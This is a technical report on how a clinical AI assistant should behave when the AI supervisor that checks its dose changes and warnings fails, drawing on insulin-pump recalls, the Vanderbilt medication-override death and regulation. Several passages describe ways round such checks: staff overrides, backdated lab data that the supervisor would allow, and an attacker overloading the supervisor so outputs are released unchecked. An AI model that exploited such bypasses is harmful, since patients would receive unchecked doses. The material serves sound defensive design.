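| Events the device must record | All drug delivery, commands and confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and acknowledgements, connections made and lost | The same, apart from a separate record of all drug delivery |

Critical events include commands, malfunctions and blocked tubes. Besides confirming that the pump reverts to basal insulin when the sensor is disconnected, a manufacturer would have to test what happens if, for example, the tube blocks while the connection is down, and how the system responds to the blockage when the connection returns.

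Neither rule specifies how many minutes a system may run without readings or what rate it should revert to. The manufacturer has to choose both values and support them with test results. ARPA-H's published targets for ADVOCATE include no comparable requirement.

The rule for algorithms also requires a plan that divides responsibility for adverse-event reporting, complaints and investigations among the makers of the connected devices. Stanford and the heart-agent companies will need a similar agreement, or each could assume that another was investigating an outage.

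### Failures in 2025

Meeting these rules does not guarantee a safe reconnection. In February 2025, Tandem began a recall over a defect in its pump software when used with Control-IQ+, a newer version of its algorithm. According to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), the software incorrectly estimated the glucose trend across a gap in sensor data if glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin.

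The recalled pump is in the class whose rule mentions re-established communication. The defect appeared only at glucose levels above 255, so reconnection tests at ordinary levels could have missed it. The record lists 63 units, but the total may be larger because FDA has a companion record for the same defect.

Tandem told customers to turn Control-IQ+ off and let the pump deliver insulin from their programmed profile. The company could do this within a day of starting the recall because the simpler therapy was already in the pump and customers knew how to use it. A hospital that had to withdraw a faulty AI supervisor would benefit from a degraded mode that it could run for weeks, not only during a server restart.

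Missed alarms are a separate problem. In July 2025, the glucose sensor maker Dexcom corrected two of its apps because they could end a session after a transmitter failure without sounding the "Sensor Failed" alert. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Apps Correction* classes this as the most serious type of recall, although nobody had reported an injury. The app displayed "No active sensor" or a "Start Sensor" screen, but a sleeping person would not have seen either. Dexcom's sensors also supply readings to automated insulin delivery systems, so a pump might have correctly reverted to basal insulin while the wearer received no low-glucose alarms from the app.

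Phones can also fail to deliver alerts that a device has sent. The American Organization for Nursing Leadership (AONL, 2025) summarises a February 2025 FDA warning about diabetes devices that use smartphones for alerts. Users had reported that alerts they thought they had set up were not delivered or heard, and the FDA linked some cases to possible serious harm, including death. A fallback that depends on someone responding must therefore check that the alert reached them.

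Two other Tandem recalls show the harm of failing closed. In July 2025, Tandem wrote to customers about a wiring fault in the speaker of certain t:slim X2 pumps that could stop insulin delivery. FDA's notice about this fault, *Insulin Pump Correction*, cites 59 reported injuries. A second notice with the same title covers Tandem's smaller Mobi pump, whose software could wrongly detect a fault in the vibration motor. The pump then stopped delivering insulin and disconnected from the sensor and the app. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by 4 November.

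These pumps stopped delivering insulin when they detected a possible alarm fault. Stopping has some justification, because a wearer might not learn of a blocked tube if the alarm failed. But the reported injuries show that a safety check can harm people by shutting down a device whose main function still works. The notices omit the number of faults, so we cannot calculate from the injury counts how often stopping led to harm. Blocking a clinical AI's emergency warnings until an engineer repaired its failed logging service would be a similar mistake.

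### What an AI supervisor can borrow

The most useful feature of these systems is that their fallback is itself a therapy. FDA's rule describes the pumps as intended for use both alone and with a connected controller, so a pump that loses its controller returns to a use that is already authorised. A clinical AI's degraded mode should likewise provide care that has already been authorised. For the heart-failure assistant, that could mean keeping each patient on the diuretic dose her clinician last approved. A clinician could also set a personal fallback in advance, as with a pump's basal program, perhaps with one permitted increase for a patient who often gains fluid.

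Omnipod 5 limits a pause to one hour. A withheld dose change should likewise have a deadline, based on how long the patient can safely stay on her present dose. The Pod also carries its own fallback, so it still works when the phone is missing. If the assistant's release step ran on the same server as its supervisor, a single crash could disable both.

The insulin recalls are also a reason to test recovery with data from before and after the gap, including extreme values. For example, after a weekend without scale readings, the assistant might mistake a four-kilogram gain over three days for a sudden gain that morning.

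### Tasks without a basal rate

When a glucose sensor drops out, the dosing algorithm cannot calculate a dose for the wearer's current glucose, so there is no new automated adjustment to release. If a supervisor fails instead, the primary system keeps producing plausible proposals. Staff are then more tempted to bypass the missing check, because they can see a finished dose change or reply that needs only a click.

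Missing sensor readings are also easy to notice because one is due every five minutes. A supervisor responds only when the software sends it a proposal, so an outage could go unnoticed on a night with no proposals unless the software sends regular test ones.

The greatest difference is that many clinical AI tasks have no safe default to continue. Insulin doses lie on a single scale, so the Pod can compare two rates and deliver the lower one. A message about a new symptom has no equivalent lower version. Repeating yesterday's advice could be dangerous, and a cautious rewrite by the same AI would be another unchecked output.

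Even the current diuretic dose is a weaker fallback than a basal rate. If the patient has become dehydrated since her clinician chose the dose, staying on it may injure her kidneys, and she has no fingerstick test to detect the problem at home. For an emergency warning, the nearest equivalent is a fixed, clinician-approved message telling the patient to call an ambulance for chest pain or trouble breathing. For a question about a new drug, it may be only a nurse's phone number, and the hospital would have to ensure that someone answered it at night.

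## Medicine-cabinet overrides and the bypassing of a safety check

Staff can bypass a safety check even when it is working, and some systems are designed to let them. Almost every US hospital keeps medicines in automated dispensing cabinets, according to KFF Health News. A nurse normally selects a drug from the patient's profile, which lists drugs that a prescriber has ordered and a pharmacist has reviewed. An override unlocks other drugs without that review, so that patients do not have to wait in an emergency. The override is a bypass in the sense used for AI supervisors, although the check here is partly human.

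### The death at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old with a brain bleed, was waiting for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her. A physician ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), which combines a federal inspection report with the hospital's reply, gives this sequence.

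| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:47 pm | The order for Versed reaches the cabinet |
| 2:49 pm | A pharmacist approves it |
| 2:59 pm | A nurse uses the override and takes vecuronium |
| 3:29 pm | Staff call the emergency team |
| 1:07 am | Murphey dies |

Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, and leaves the patient conscious. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, had typed "VE" into the cabinet's search box. The cabinet searched by generic name, so it found no Versed. She triggered the override, typed "VE" again and chose the first drug on the list. She told inspectors that she read the mixing instructions on the vial but did not recheck its name.

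The pharmacist had approved the right drug ten minutes earlier, and according to the University of Florida's (2022) summary of the case, it was on Murphey's profile under its generic name. In an AI supervisor's terms, the verdict was "allow" and it arrived on time, but the nurse could not find it. A search that recognised both the brand and generic names would probably have led her to the approved order.

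Vaught used the override to take a drug that no physician had ordered for Murphey and no pharmacist had reviewed for her. A barcode scan at the bedside might have caught the mistake, but Radiology's scanning system was still pending when inspectors arrived ten months later. No one monitored Murphey after the injection, and hospital policy did not specify how staff should do so.

Two warnings appeared. A staff member told inspectors that a red box on the cabinet's screen said overrides were for STAT (immediate) orders. The vial's red cap read "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". The box warned only about the override, and by the time Vaught held the vial, she believed she had found the sedative.

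### Had overrides become routine?

The times come from the cabinet's log, and inspectors saw the vial. The evidence that overrides were routine is mostly testimony, and some of it conflicts.

Vaught told the state nursing board that nurses used overrides every day, even for bags of fluid. She said an upgrade to the hospital's records system was delaying the cabinets and that the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get round the delays. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides*, she also said that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days.

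Others supported part of this account. KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that Ethan Gulley, a former Vanderbilt nurse called by the prosecution, testified that all the hospital's nurses faced cabinet delays in late 2017 and could use overrides to get round them. The Advisory Board (2022) quotes similar testimony from a nurse educator in the hospital's neurological intensive care unit. But the hospital's medication safety officer testified that the hospital had resolved the technical problems weeks before the death. Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied that nurses widely used overrides to get round delays.

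Both sides could be right, because a habit that starts during a fault can continue after the repair. If Vaught's figure is accurate and the red box appeared at every override, nurses would have seen it about 20 times while caring for this one patient. Nurses soon learn little from a warning that appears as often for a bag of fluid as for a paralysing drug.

In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect, after prosecutors called the override reckless. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a nonprofit that collects reports of medication errors, condemned the verdict in ECRI's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict*. A state investigator had testified that the health department believed the hospital also bore heavy responsibility. Whoever was to blame, the system let one nurse type two letters and obtain a paralysing drug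 for a patient who was not in an emergency.

### How often nurses override barcode checks

Better measurements exist for another check, in which a nurse scans barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband, and the computer raises an alert if either does not match the order. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied this check at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and interviewed nurses, joined staff meetings and analysed one month of override logs from four of the hospitals.

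| | Drug check | Patient check |
|---|---|---|
| Records analysed | 307,698 | 142,203 |
| Overrides with a codable reason | 31,772 (10.3%) | 6,035 (4.2%) |
| Most common reason | Would not scan, cause unspecified (24,620) | Wristband missing or unreadable (3,631) |
| Second most common | Barcode missing or unreadable (5,062) | Dead battery or other equipment failure (1,334) |

An override is not necessarily an error, since a nurse who cannot scan a torn label may still give the right drug. Koppel and colleagues did not measure how many overrides harmed patients, and the figures are two decades old. However, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review, still lists poor connectivity, unusable barcodes and a bad fit with nurses' work among the obstacles.

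Emergencies explain few of the recorded overrides. The categories that could include emergencies account for about 300 of the 31,772 drug overrides (1%), though some overrides recorded as unspecified scanning failures may also have been emergencies. Nurses seem to have used the override mostly because the equipment or the barcode did not work.

The logs also miss some bypasses. Koppel and colleagues identified 15 types of workaround. In one, nurses scanned spare copies of patients' wristbands that staff had stuck to doorjambs, carts and supply-room walls, and the computer recorded a successful check even though nobody had scanned the wristband on the patient. Similarly, a clerk using the heart-failure assistant could re-enter an eight-month-old kidney result with today's date. The supervisor would return "allow", and the log would not show the bypass.

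### Causes that a manufacturer controls

Koppel and colleagues list 31 causes of workarounds. Some are the hospital's responsibility, such as short staffing, but the manufacturer can address many of the others.

One reason nurses bypass a check is the time and trouble it takes. Nurses had to click through several screens, wait for lost connections and push computer carts that did not fit into patients' rooms. Batteries failed so often that one hospital system replaced them in every machine. A slow AI supervisor would create the same pressure to bypass it even if it always answered before its timeout, because a nurse with a patient on the phone may not wait that long.

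False alarms also lead to overrides. In one example from the logs, a pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets, but the scanner accepted only the barcode of a single 40 mg tablet. The dose was right, but the nurse had to override the check to give it.

False alarms can quickly teach staff to override, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1% of the heart-failure assistant's 180 daily dose changes would do harm, and the supervisor blocks 90% of those. If it also blocks 5% of the sound changes, it blocks between ten and eleven changes a day, about nine of which are sound. A nurse who overrode every block without reading it would be right about 85% of the time. If the supervisor blocked only 1% of sound changes, nearly half of its blocks would be correct, and the nurse would have much more reason to read them.

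Staff also use the override when it is easier than the proper route. To record half a dose correctly, a nurse had to change the record, give a reason and create an order for the remainder. Some nurses scanned the same tablet twice instead, which recorded a full dose. At Vanderbilt, staff could find the approved drug only by searching for its generic name, while the override brought up a drug after they typed two letters.

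The last two causes are missing expiry dates and missing reviews. Permission to override during an upgrade can become normal practice if it has no end date. If nobody reviews the overrides, the manufacturer does not learn that its check is too slow or too often wrong, so the reasons for overriding remain.

### Why keep an override at all?

Some patients cannot wait for a check. Doctors use paralysing drugs to place a breathing tube in a patient who is failing to breathe, and even the two minutes a pharmacist took to review Murphey's order could be too long. After her death, a group of Vanderbilt's physicians, nurses and pharmacists reconsidered which of these drugs nurses could obtain by override. In March 2018 they removed vecuronium from the override list but kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, because they judged that being without it in an emergency was the greater risk.

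Removing the override entirely might not stop staff from bypassing the check. A nurse who cannot override a barcode check can still scan a copy of the wristband, which leaves a false record instead of an accurate one. With the heart-failure assistant, a clinician whose patient is rapidly filling with fluid may need to raise the dose while the supervisor is blocking the increase because of an old kidney result. An override would leave a record that someone can follow up, but phoning the patient with the new dose would not.

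### Controls on the emergency route

ISMP's guidance is meant to keep overrides available for emergencies without letting them become routine. ISMP considers the patient's profile the safest way to take a drug from a cabinet, according to American Nurse's *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets*. AORN's *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe* relays advice from ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, that staff should override only when even a short delay would put a patient at risk. ECRI also wants hospital leaders to track how often staff use overrides, and cites ISMP's finding that staff too often treat them as routine.

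Since 2019, ISMP has also recommended that cabinets require at least the first five letters of a drug's name, especially for overrides. Someone who typed "VERSE" would not be offered vecuronium. But prednisone and prednisolone share their first five letters. In ECRI's *ISMP Issues Call to Action to Prevent Errors with Automated Dispensing Cabinets*, ISMP calls the rule an interim measure and asks for further changes to the technology. A Detroit nurse told KFF Health News that the longer search made drugs more of a hassle to obtain but seemed "inherently safer". Requiring a few extra keystrokes for an override is reasonable, provided the ordinary route stays quick.

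Manufacturers' default settings affect how many hospitals get this protection. Omnicell added the five-letter search to its cabinets in 2020, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that customers had to switch it on, so many probably had not. BD, which makes the rival Pyxis cabinets, planned to make it standard. A manufacturer of clinical AI should ship its override with the controls on, so that a control is missing only if the hospital has chosen to remove it.

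Vanderbilt introduced most of its controls in November 2018, after the federal inspection and 11 months after the death. The table lists them beside possible controls for the heart-failure assistant.

| Control | Vanderbilt's paralysing drugs | Heart-failure assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Limited scope | Vecuronium off the override list; nurses must search for "PARA" to find the others | Each override releases one dose change for one patient |
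| Named authority | A hospital committee approves the list and reassesses it every year | Only clinicians on a list that the clinic keeps can override |
| Stated reason | None in the plan | The clinician says why the patient cannot wait |
| Automatic expiry | None in the plan | The permission lapses after one use or one hour |
| Second check | Two nurses check the drug before giving it | A second clinician checks the dose, afterwards if there is no time before |
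| Review | Monthly reports for three months, then periodic ones | A clinician reviews every override the next working day |

The second check depends on how carefully the second clinician does it. Koppel and colleagues found second nurses confirming high-risk drugs without looking at them. This was an early example of the declining scrutiny that also affects people who review AI outputs. It helps if the second clinician has to enter the dose independently instead of clicking "agree".

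The reasons staff give for overrides can be just as uninformative. The barcode systems required a reason for each override, yet more than three-quarters of the reasons for drug overrides amounted to "it would not scan". An engineer cannot tell from that whether to replace the scanner or the label. The assistant's software could record the technical cause automatically, such as a timeout or a missing kidney result, and ask the clinician only for the clinical reason.

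At Vanderbilt, staff may have kept overriding out of habit after the delays ended. To guard against this, a clinic that permits overrides while engineers repair the supervisor should end the permission at a set time unless a named person renews it. Before renewing it, that person should check whether the fault still exists.

Reviewing every override is practical only when there are few of them. The four hospitals in the barcode study recorded just over 1,000 drug overrides a day, far more than anyone could examine properly. If the heart-failure clinic overrode its supervisor at the same 10.3% rate, it would have 18 or 19 cases a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take over an hour and a half. The manufacturer therefore has to reduce the slow checks and false alarms first. Vanderbilt limited its monthly reports to paralysing drugs, which makes the work manageable but would miss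 the daily overrides for fluids that Vaught described. Counting all overrides by ward and cause would show when overriding was becoming routine.

The manufacturer should collect these counts from its own software instead of relying only on hospitals to report problems. Vanderbilt did not report the medication error involving Murphey to state or federal regulators, although the law required it to. The regulators learned of the error months later from an anonymous tip.

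## What a fallback specification should contain

The table compares the six cases.

| Case | What failed or could fail | Default response | Who takes over | How normal service resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADVOCATE's heart agents | The supervisor gives no verdict | None published | Not specified | Not specified |
| Patient-portal assistant (Alignment Flywheel) | The supervisor misses its time limit | Blocks high-risk actions; may release others and log them | Auditors, who may be software | Auditors correct the supervisor |
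| Inconclusive checks (CareGuardAI, Runtime Assurance Contracts) | A draft scores badly, or a condition comes back unknown | Rewrites, then refuses; or holds the action | A clinician | New information or a clinician's approval |
| Diagnosis (IDx-DR, DERM) | Unusable photographs, or a patient outside the evidence | Gives no autonomous result | An eye specialist or dermatologist | A usable retake; DERM's cases stay with the dermatologist |
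| Insulin delivery (Omnipod 5) | Sensor readings stop or look wrong | Delivers the lower of two basal rates | The wearer | A valid reading, or the wearer's confirmation if readings looked wrong |
| Vanderbilt's medicine cabinet | A nurse could not find an approved drug | The override opened the cabinet without a pharmacist's review | One nurse | Engineers had reportedly fixed the delays, but overriding may have continued |

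IDx-DR and Omnipod 5 have the most complete fallbacks, because both tell the user what to do next and what has to happen before the device resumes. Most of the designs for AI supervisors specify only the default response. Only Runtime Assurance Contracts sets a deadline for the person who takes over.

### Comparing the two harms

When no verdict arrives, the software can do harm by releasing a bad output or by withholding a good one. Let *p* be the chance that the output is harmful and *W* the harm it does if so. Let *M* be the harm to a patient who goes without a sound output for as long as the software withholds it. Failing open costs *pW* on average and failing closed costs (1 − *p*)*M*, so failing open is better when

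*p* < *M* / (*M* + *W*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful dose change does 100 points of harm and each hour of delay to a sound one does 0.05 points. After four hours *M* is 0.2, so releasing unchecked dose changes would make sense only if fewer than one in 500 were harmful. In the earlier example one in 100 was harmful, so the software should hold them. Holding them would do more harm than releasing them only after about 20 hours, and a clinician should have decided well before then.

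Suppose a false emergency warning does 1 point of harm and a missing one does 1,000. Failing open is then better unless more than 99.9% of the proposed warnings are false.

The result for warnings is robust, since the limit would still be 99% if a missing warning did only a tenth as much harm. The result for doses is less robust. If delay did ten times as much harm, waiting would become the more harmful option after about two hours. Delay may well be that harmful for a patient who left hospital last week, so the manufacturer should ask heart-failure clinicians for their estimates and consider a shorter deadline for such patients.

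The value of *p* also depends on why the verdict is missing. In the earlier example of the supervisor's slow third stage, 90 of the 900 late dose changes were harmful. At that rate, holding them rather than releasing them would remain the better choice for more than nine days.

### The case for always failing closed

A manufacturer could avoid these estimates by withholding every output that has no verdict. Every output that reaches a patient would then have passed the check, so the claimed protection would apply to all of them, even during an outage. Engineers would also have only one rule to build and test.

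A single rule also avoids the risk of putting an output in the wrong category. If reminders fail open and the primary system labels its own outputs, a message containing a dosing instruction, such as "See you on Tuesday, and take two water pills until then", could be labelled a reminder and sent unchecked. Failing open also gives people a reason to break the supervisor. A clinician tired of its blocks, or an attacker who wanted to reach patients, could overload it to get outputs released unchecked.

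The weakness is the assumption that withholding an output restores the patient's previous care. Before the clinic introduced the assistant, a patient with a tight chest would have telephoned someone, but now he types a message and waits for a reply. Tandem's insulin pumps did similar harm when they stopped delivering insulin because of a possible alarm fault.

The manufacturer can keep much of the rule by applying it to the AI's wording, so that no text the AI has written reaches a patient without a usable verdict or a clinician's approval. Where silence would be dangerous, the software sends a fixed warning that clinicians approved in advance. Only the decision to send it goes unchecked, so an attacker who took down the supervisor could cause false warnings but could not change anyone's dose. The drawback is that a fixed warning cannot mention the patient's own drugs or history.

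The release step has to enforce this limit, because instructions to the AI are not reliable enough. Nasarian and colleagues found that their controller's instructions cut violations on risky prescription requests from 57.7% to 11.3%. If a clinic only told its assistant not to discuss doses during an outage, some dosing advice would probably still get through.

### The specification for the heart-failure assistant

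The deadlines below are examples, and a clinic would set its own. The owner is the person who has to make sure the action happens.

| Output | Condition | Deadline | Action | Message to patient | Message to clinician | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Unavailable | At once | Send a fixed template with details from the booking system | Date, place and clinic's number | Daily count | Clinic manager |
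| Reminder | Delayed | 1 hour | As above | As above | Daily count | Clinic manager |
| Reminder | Inconclusive | Next working day, or before the appointment if sooner | A clerk checks the booking | None until checked | None | Clinic manager |
| Reminder | Suspected silent failure | At once | Use the template for all reminders; a clerk checks those already sent | Correction if needed | Number of wrong reminders | Clinic manager |
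| Dose change | Unavailable | Decision within 4 hours | Hold; send to the duty clinician at once | "Stay on your current dose. We will contact you by 3 pm." | "Unchecked: supervisor down", with the patient's data | Duty clinician |
| Dose change | Delayed | 10 minutes for a verdict, then 4 hours for a decision | Hold; send to the duty clinician after 10 minutes | As above | "Unchecked: no verdict in time" | Duty clinician |
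| Dose change | Inconclusive | Decision within 4 hours | Hold; order the missing test once | "Stay on your current dose. You need a blood test." | The reason, such as an old kidney result | Duty clinician |
| Dose change | Suspected silent failure | Stop at once; ring patients within 4 hours | Hold all dose changes, even those with an "allow"; review recent ones | A call to anyone whose dose changed since the last passed test | List of those patients | Hospital safety lead |
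| Emergency warning | Unavailable | At once | Send the fixed warning; page the duty clinician | "Call an ambulance now if you have chest pain or trouble breathing." | "Unchecked warning sent: ring within 15 minutes" | Duty clinician |
| Emergency warning | Delayed | 5 seconds | As above | As above | As above | Duty clinician |
| Emergency warning | Inconclusive | At once | As above | As above | As above, with the reason | Duty clinician |
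| Emergency warning | Suspected silent failure | At once | Send the fixed warning even if the verdict is "block" | As above | As above, plus a list of warnings blocked since the last passed test | Duty clinician |

The first two conditions differ because an error message or an open circuit breaker shows that no verdict is coming, so there is little point in waiting. The four-hour deadline applies even at night and at weekends, so the clinic needs someone on call. Every message about a withheld dose should repeat the symptoms that call for an ambulance, since the patient may get worse while she waits.

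A silent failure produces no error, so the specification has to state what evidence is enough to suspect one. The software could send the supervisor a made-up, plainly dangerous dose change every 15 minutes and treat any verdict other than "block" as a suspected silent failure. It could also count how many real dose changes the supervisor blocks. If the supervisor normally blocks 3% of the 180 daily dose changes, a day without a single block would happen by chance about once in 240 days.

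The invented cases reveal a fault much sooner. About two real dose changes arrive in 15 minutes, compared with 180 in a day, so finding the fault early leaves staff with far fewer patients to ring. But a single invented case can miss a fault that affects only some checks, such as a stalled laboratory feed, so the manufacturer should rotate several.

The table cannot help when the primary system fails to propose a needed warning. As a partial substitute during an outage, the software could search patients' messages for a short list of phrases, such as "chest pain" and "can't breathe", and send the fixed warning when it finds one. The search would miss unusual wording and sometimes frighten people who had written "no chest pain".

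### Late verdicts, recovery, bypasses and new versions

As in the patient-portal case, a late "allow" releases nothing. A late "block" goes to the duty clinician.

After an ordinary outage, the software can resume by itself once the supervisor has blocked the invented dangerous doses and allowed a few plainly safe ones. After a suspected silent failure, the manufacturer has to find the cause and the hospital's safety lead has to approve the restart. In both cases the software discards any dose changes still on hold, and the primary system makes new proposals from current data. The primary system also needs a record of what the duty clinician decided in the meantime, or it may propose an increase she rejected an hour earlier.

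A clinician on the clinic's list may release a held dose change for one patient, subject to the override limits described for medicine cabinets. Nobody at the hospital may switch a whole type of output to fail open, however long the outage lasts, because doing so would change the product's design, and the manufacturer would have to justify that change in the risk file.

New versions of the supervisor need rules because an update is a likely moment for a silent failure. Malomgré and Simoens give each version of their supervisor, including each batch of patches, an identifier. The heart-failure software should record that identifier with every verdict, so that staff can find the patients whom a faulty version affected. Three further rules would help:

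- A new version runs beside the old one, without deciding anything, until the manufacturer has compared their verdicts.
- The old version stays ready for use, so that engineers can return to it within minutes.
- An unannounced change counts as a suspected silent failure. A supervisor that relies on another company's language model could change overnight if that company updates the model.

### Whether clinicians can clear the queue

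A fallback that sends every unchecked output to a clinician works only if a clinician has time to review them. In a four-hour outage, about 333 of the day's 2,000 proposals would need review: 300 reminders, 30 dose changes and three warnings. One reviewer checking 30 an hour would need about 11 hours. If she started as soon as the supervisor failed, she would still have about 213 left when the supervisor recovered. If she took them in order, a warning that arrived in the last minute of the outage would wait about seven hours.

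Under the specification, she receives only the 30 dose changes and the calls about the three warnings. The dose changes would take an hour at two minutes each, but two minutes is hardly enough to read a record and phone a patient. At ten minutes each, they would take five hours.

The clinic can work out how long an outage its staff can cope with. If *a* proposals arrive each hour, staff review *r* of them and each patient may wait *d* hours, the deadline holds for an outage of up to

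*rd* / (*a* − *r*) hours,

provided that *a* is larger than *r*. If it isn't, staff can keep up indefinitely. The assistant proposes 7.5 dose changes an hour. A clinician who does nothing else can review six an hour, so she can meet the four-hour deadline for 16 hours. If she can spare only half her time, she reviews three an hour, and patients whose proposals arrive more than 2 hours 40 minutes into the outage will wait too long. The specification should state this limit and name a second clinician whom the software pages before the clinic reaches it. Stopping the proposals would only hide the queue, because the patients would still be gaining fluid.

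Inconclusive verdicts take up the same staff's time on ordinary days. With the narrower inconclusive band in the earlier example, about nine dose changes a day go to a clinician, which takes an hour and a half at ten minutes each.

The health systems in ARPA-H's programme could do this calculation as they map their clinical resources and workflows in detail, which ARPA-H expects them to have done by the end of the first year. Kaiser Permanente plans to use the agents across more than 260 clinics, and a queue that a large medical centre could handle might overwhelm a small clinic.

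### What European law requires

Annex I of the EU's medical-device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), requires manufacturers to take appropriate steps in the event of a single fault to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible consequent risks or impairment of performance" (quoted in MedTech Intelligence). An unreachable supervisor is such a fault. On a plain reading, the requirement covers both the risk of releasing an unchecked dose and the loss of performance when the software withholds a warning. A manufacturer that made everything fail closed would therefore still have to justify the missing warnings.

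Other parts of Annex I support particular elements of the specification. The manufacturer must estimate risks from foreseeable misuse, which would include staff bypassing a slow check. It must also reduce risks from interactions between its software and surrounding computer systems, such as a hospital firewall blocking the supervisor. If a device works in combination with another, the whole combination, including the connection, must be safe, and the label or instructions must state any restrictions. This requirement would plausibly apply to an assistant that uses another company's supervisor.

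The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. An AI component of a medical device is high-risk if it is a safety component and the device needs an outside body's assessment, as software that changes drug doses normally would. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. The definition now covers a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers health and safety. An AI supervisor over dose changes meets both tests. Calling it a quality-control or efficiency tool would not exempt it, because the exemption for such tools does not apply if their failure would endanger health.

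Under the Act's rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to override the system's output and to stop the system so that it "come[s] to a halt in a safe state". For the assistant, a safe state would keep patients on their last approved dose and keep the fixed warnings running, so a stop button that also silenced the warnings would be hard to defend.

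The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to faults in themselves and their surroundings. It mentions "backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to achieve this but does not require them. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, which reproduces explanatory text from the AI Act, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when something goes wrong. Neither text sets a deadline or specifies whether a system should fail open or closed.

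These duties will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, a year later than lawmakers first planned. (The 2 December 2027 date applies to a separate list of uses in Annex III of the Act.) A design on sale by 2 August 2028 is exempt until its maker changes it significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A manufacturer might therefore put off replacing a weak supervisor with a better one, because the replacement could count as a significant change and end the exemption.

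The AI Act's duties may also shrink. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give equal protection, and it may then limit the Act's requirements, including Articles 14 and 15. The European Commission (2025) has separately proposed revising the medical-device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws. If lawmakers moved medical devices to the part of that list where they put machinery in July, most of the Act would no longer apply directly to these devices. The device law's single-fault rule already applies, so a manufacturer has good reason to base its specification on that rule.

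### What FDA expects in the documentation

The US guidance, FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions*, is not binding and predates the agency's current quality-system rule. It sets two levels of documentation. According to the regulatory-software company Rimsys, the "Enhanced" level applies if the failure of any software function in the device could create a probable risk of death or serious injury. RAPS's *FDA revamps device software premarket submissions* reports that FDA also wants a rationale for the chosen level, with references to the risk management file where appropriate.

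A supervisor probably cannot lower that level. The device-design firm StarFish Medical, commenting on the 2021 draft, notes that FDA judges risk before considering any risk controls, whereas the software standard IEC 62304 classifies software after considering them. A manufacturer would therefore have to assess the heart-failure assistant as if nothing checked its doses. The doses also go unchecked in an outage that fails open, so the same analysis can support the choice of fallback.

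### Dividing the work between manufacturer and hospital

Article 14 allows a manufacturer to build oversight measures into the system or to identify, before sale, measures that are appropriate for the hospital to carry out. The manufacturer may therefore leave the review queue to the hospital. But if it writes "a clinician reviews held outputs" without working out how many outputs will be held, it has not shown that the measure is appropriate.

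| Element | Manufacturer | Hospital | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of default | Compares both harms for each output type in the risk file | Confirms that the defaults suit its patients | Single-fault rule; FDA guidance |
| Deadlines and messages | Builds the timers and drafts the fixed messages | Approves the wording; supplies telephone numbers | AI Act, Article 14 |
| Review queue | States how many cases an outage creates per hour | Provides staff, including at night | AI Act, Article 14 |
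| Stop and override | Builds controls that leave the system in a safe state | Names the people who may use them | AI Act, Article 14 |
| Silent failure and recovery | Runs the test cases and finds the cause | Rings affected patients; approves the restart | AI Act, Article 15 |
| Connection to the supervisor | Shows that the combination is safe; states its limits | Keeps its network within those limits | Annex I, section 14 |
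| New versions | Compares versions and announces changes | Checks that its contacts and workflows still fit | Annex I, section 3 |

When another company supplies the supervisor, the amended AI Act requires that company and the maker of the high-risk system to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The agreement could sensibly include an availability figure, notice of new versions and a telephone number that is staffed at night.

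The requirement does not cover suppliers that publish their components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. ARPA-H strongly prefers an open-source supervisor for ADVOCATE. If Stanford publishes one and a European manufacturer adopts it, the Act may not require Stanford to promise anything about availability or updates. The manufacturer would then have to run and monitor its own copy, or pay another company to do so.

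## How to test the fallback

A manufacturer can check most of the specification by starting every test from one property:

> An output that requires a verdict takes effect only if there is a valid, current verdict for that exact output, or if a specified fallback or authorised bypass applies and the software records it.

"Valid" excludes a blank answer. "Current" excludes an "allow" that the supervisor gave before this morning's kidney result arrived. "That exact output" excludes an "allow" for another patient, or for 40 mg when the message says 80 mg.

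Software that withheld everything would satisfy this release property. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which covers checks on AI agents' actions, describes a verifier that refuses everything as safe but useless. So each test also has to confirm that the right fallback happened on time.

### Enforcing the property at the point of release

The release step should be the only component that can send anything to a patient. In the heart-failure assistant, it alone would hold the password to the messaging service, so the primary system could not go round it. For each dose change, the release step would:

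1. Find the verdict for that proposal and continue only if it is "allow".
2. Confirm that the supervisor checked the same patient and the same text. A fingerprint, a short code that changes if any character of the text changes, makes this quick.
3. Confirm that no newer test result has arrived, that the supervisor's rules have not changed and that the verdict has not expired.
4. Record the release and send the message.

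If any of these checks fails, the release step starts the fallback. Nothing goes out by default, so a supervisor crash cannot release a dose.

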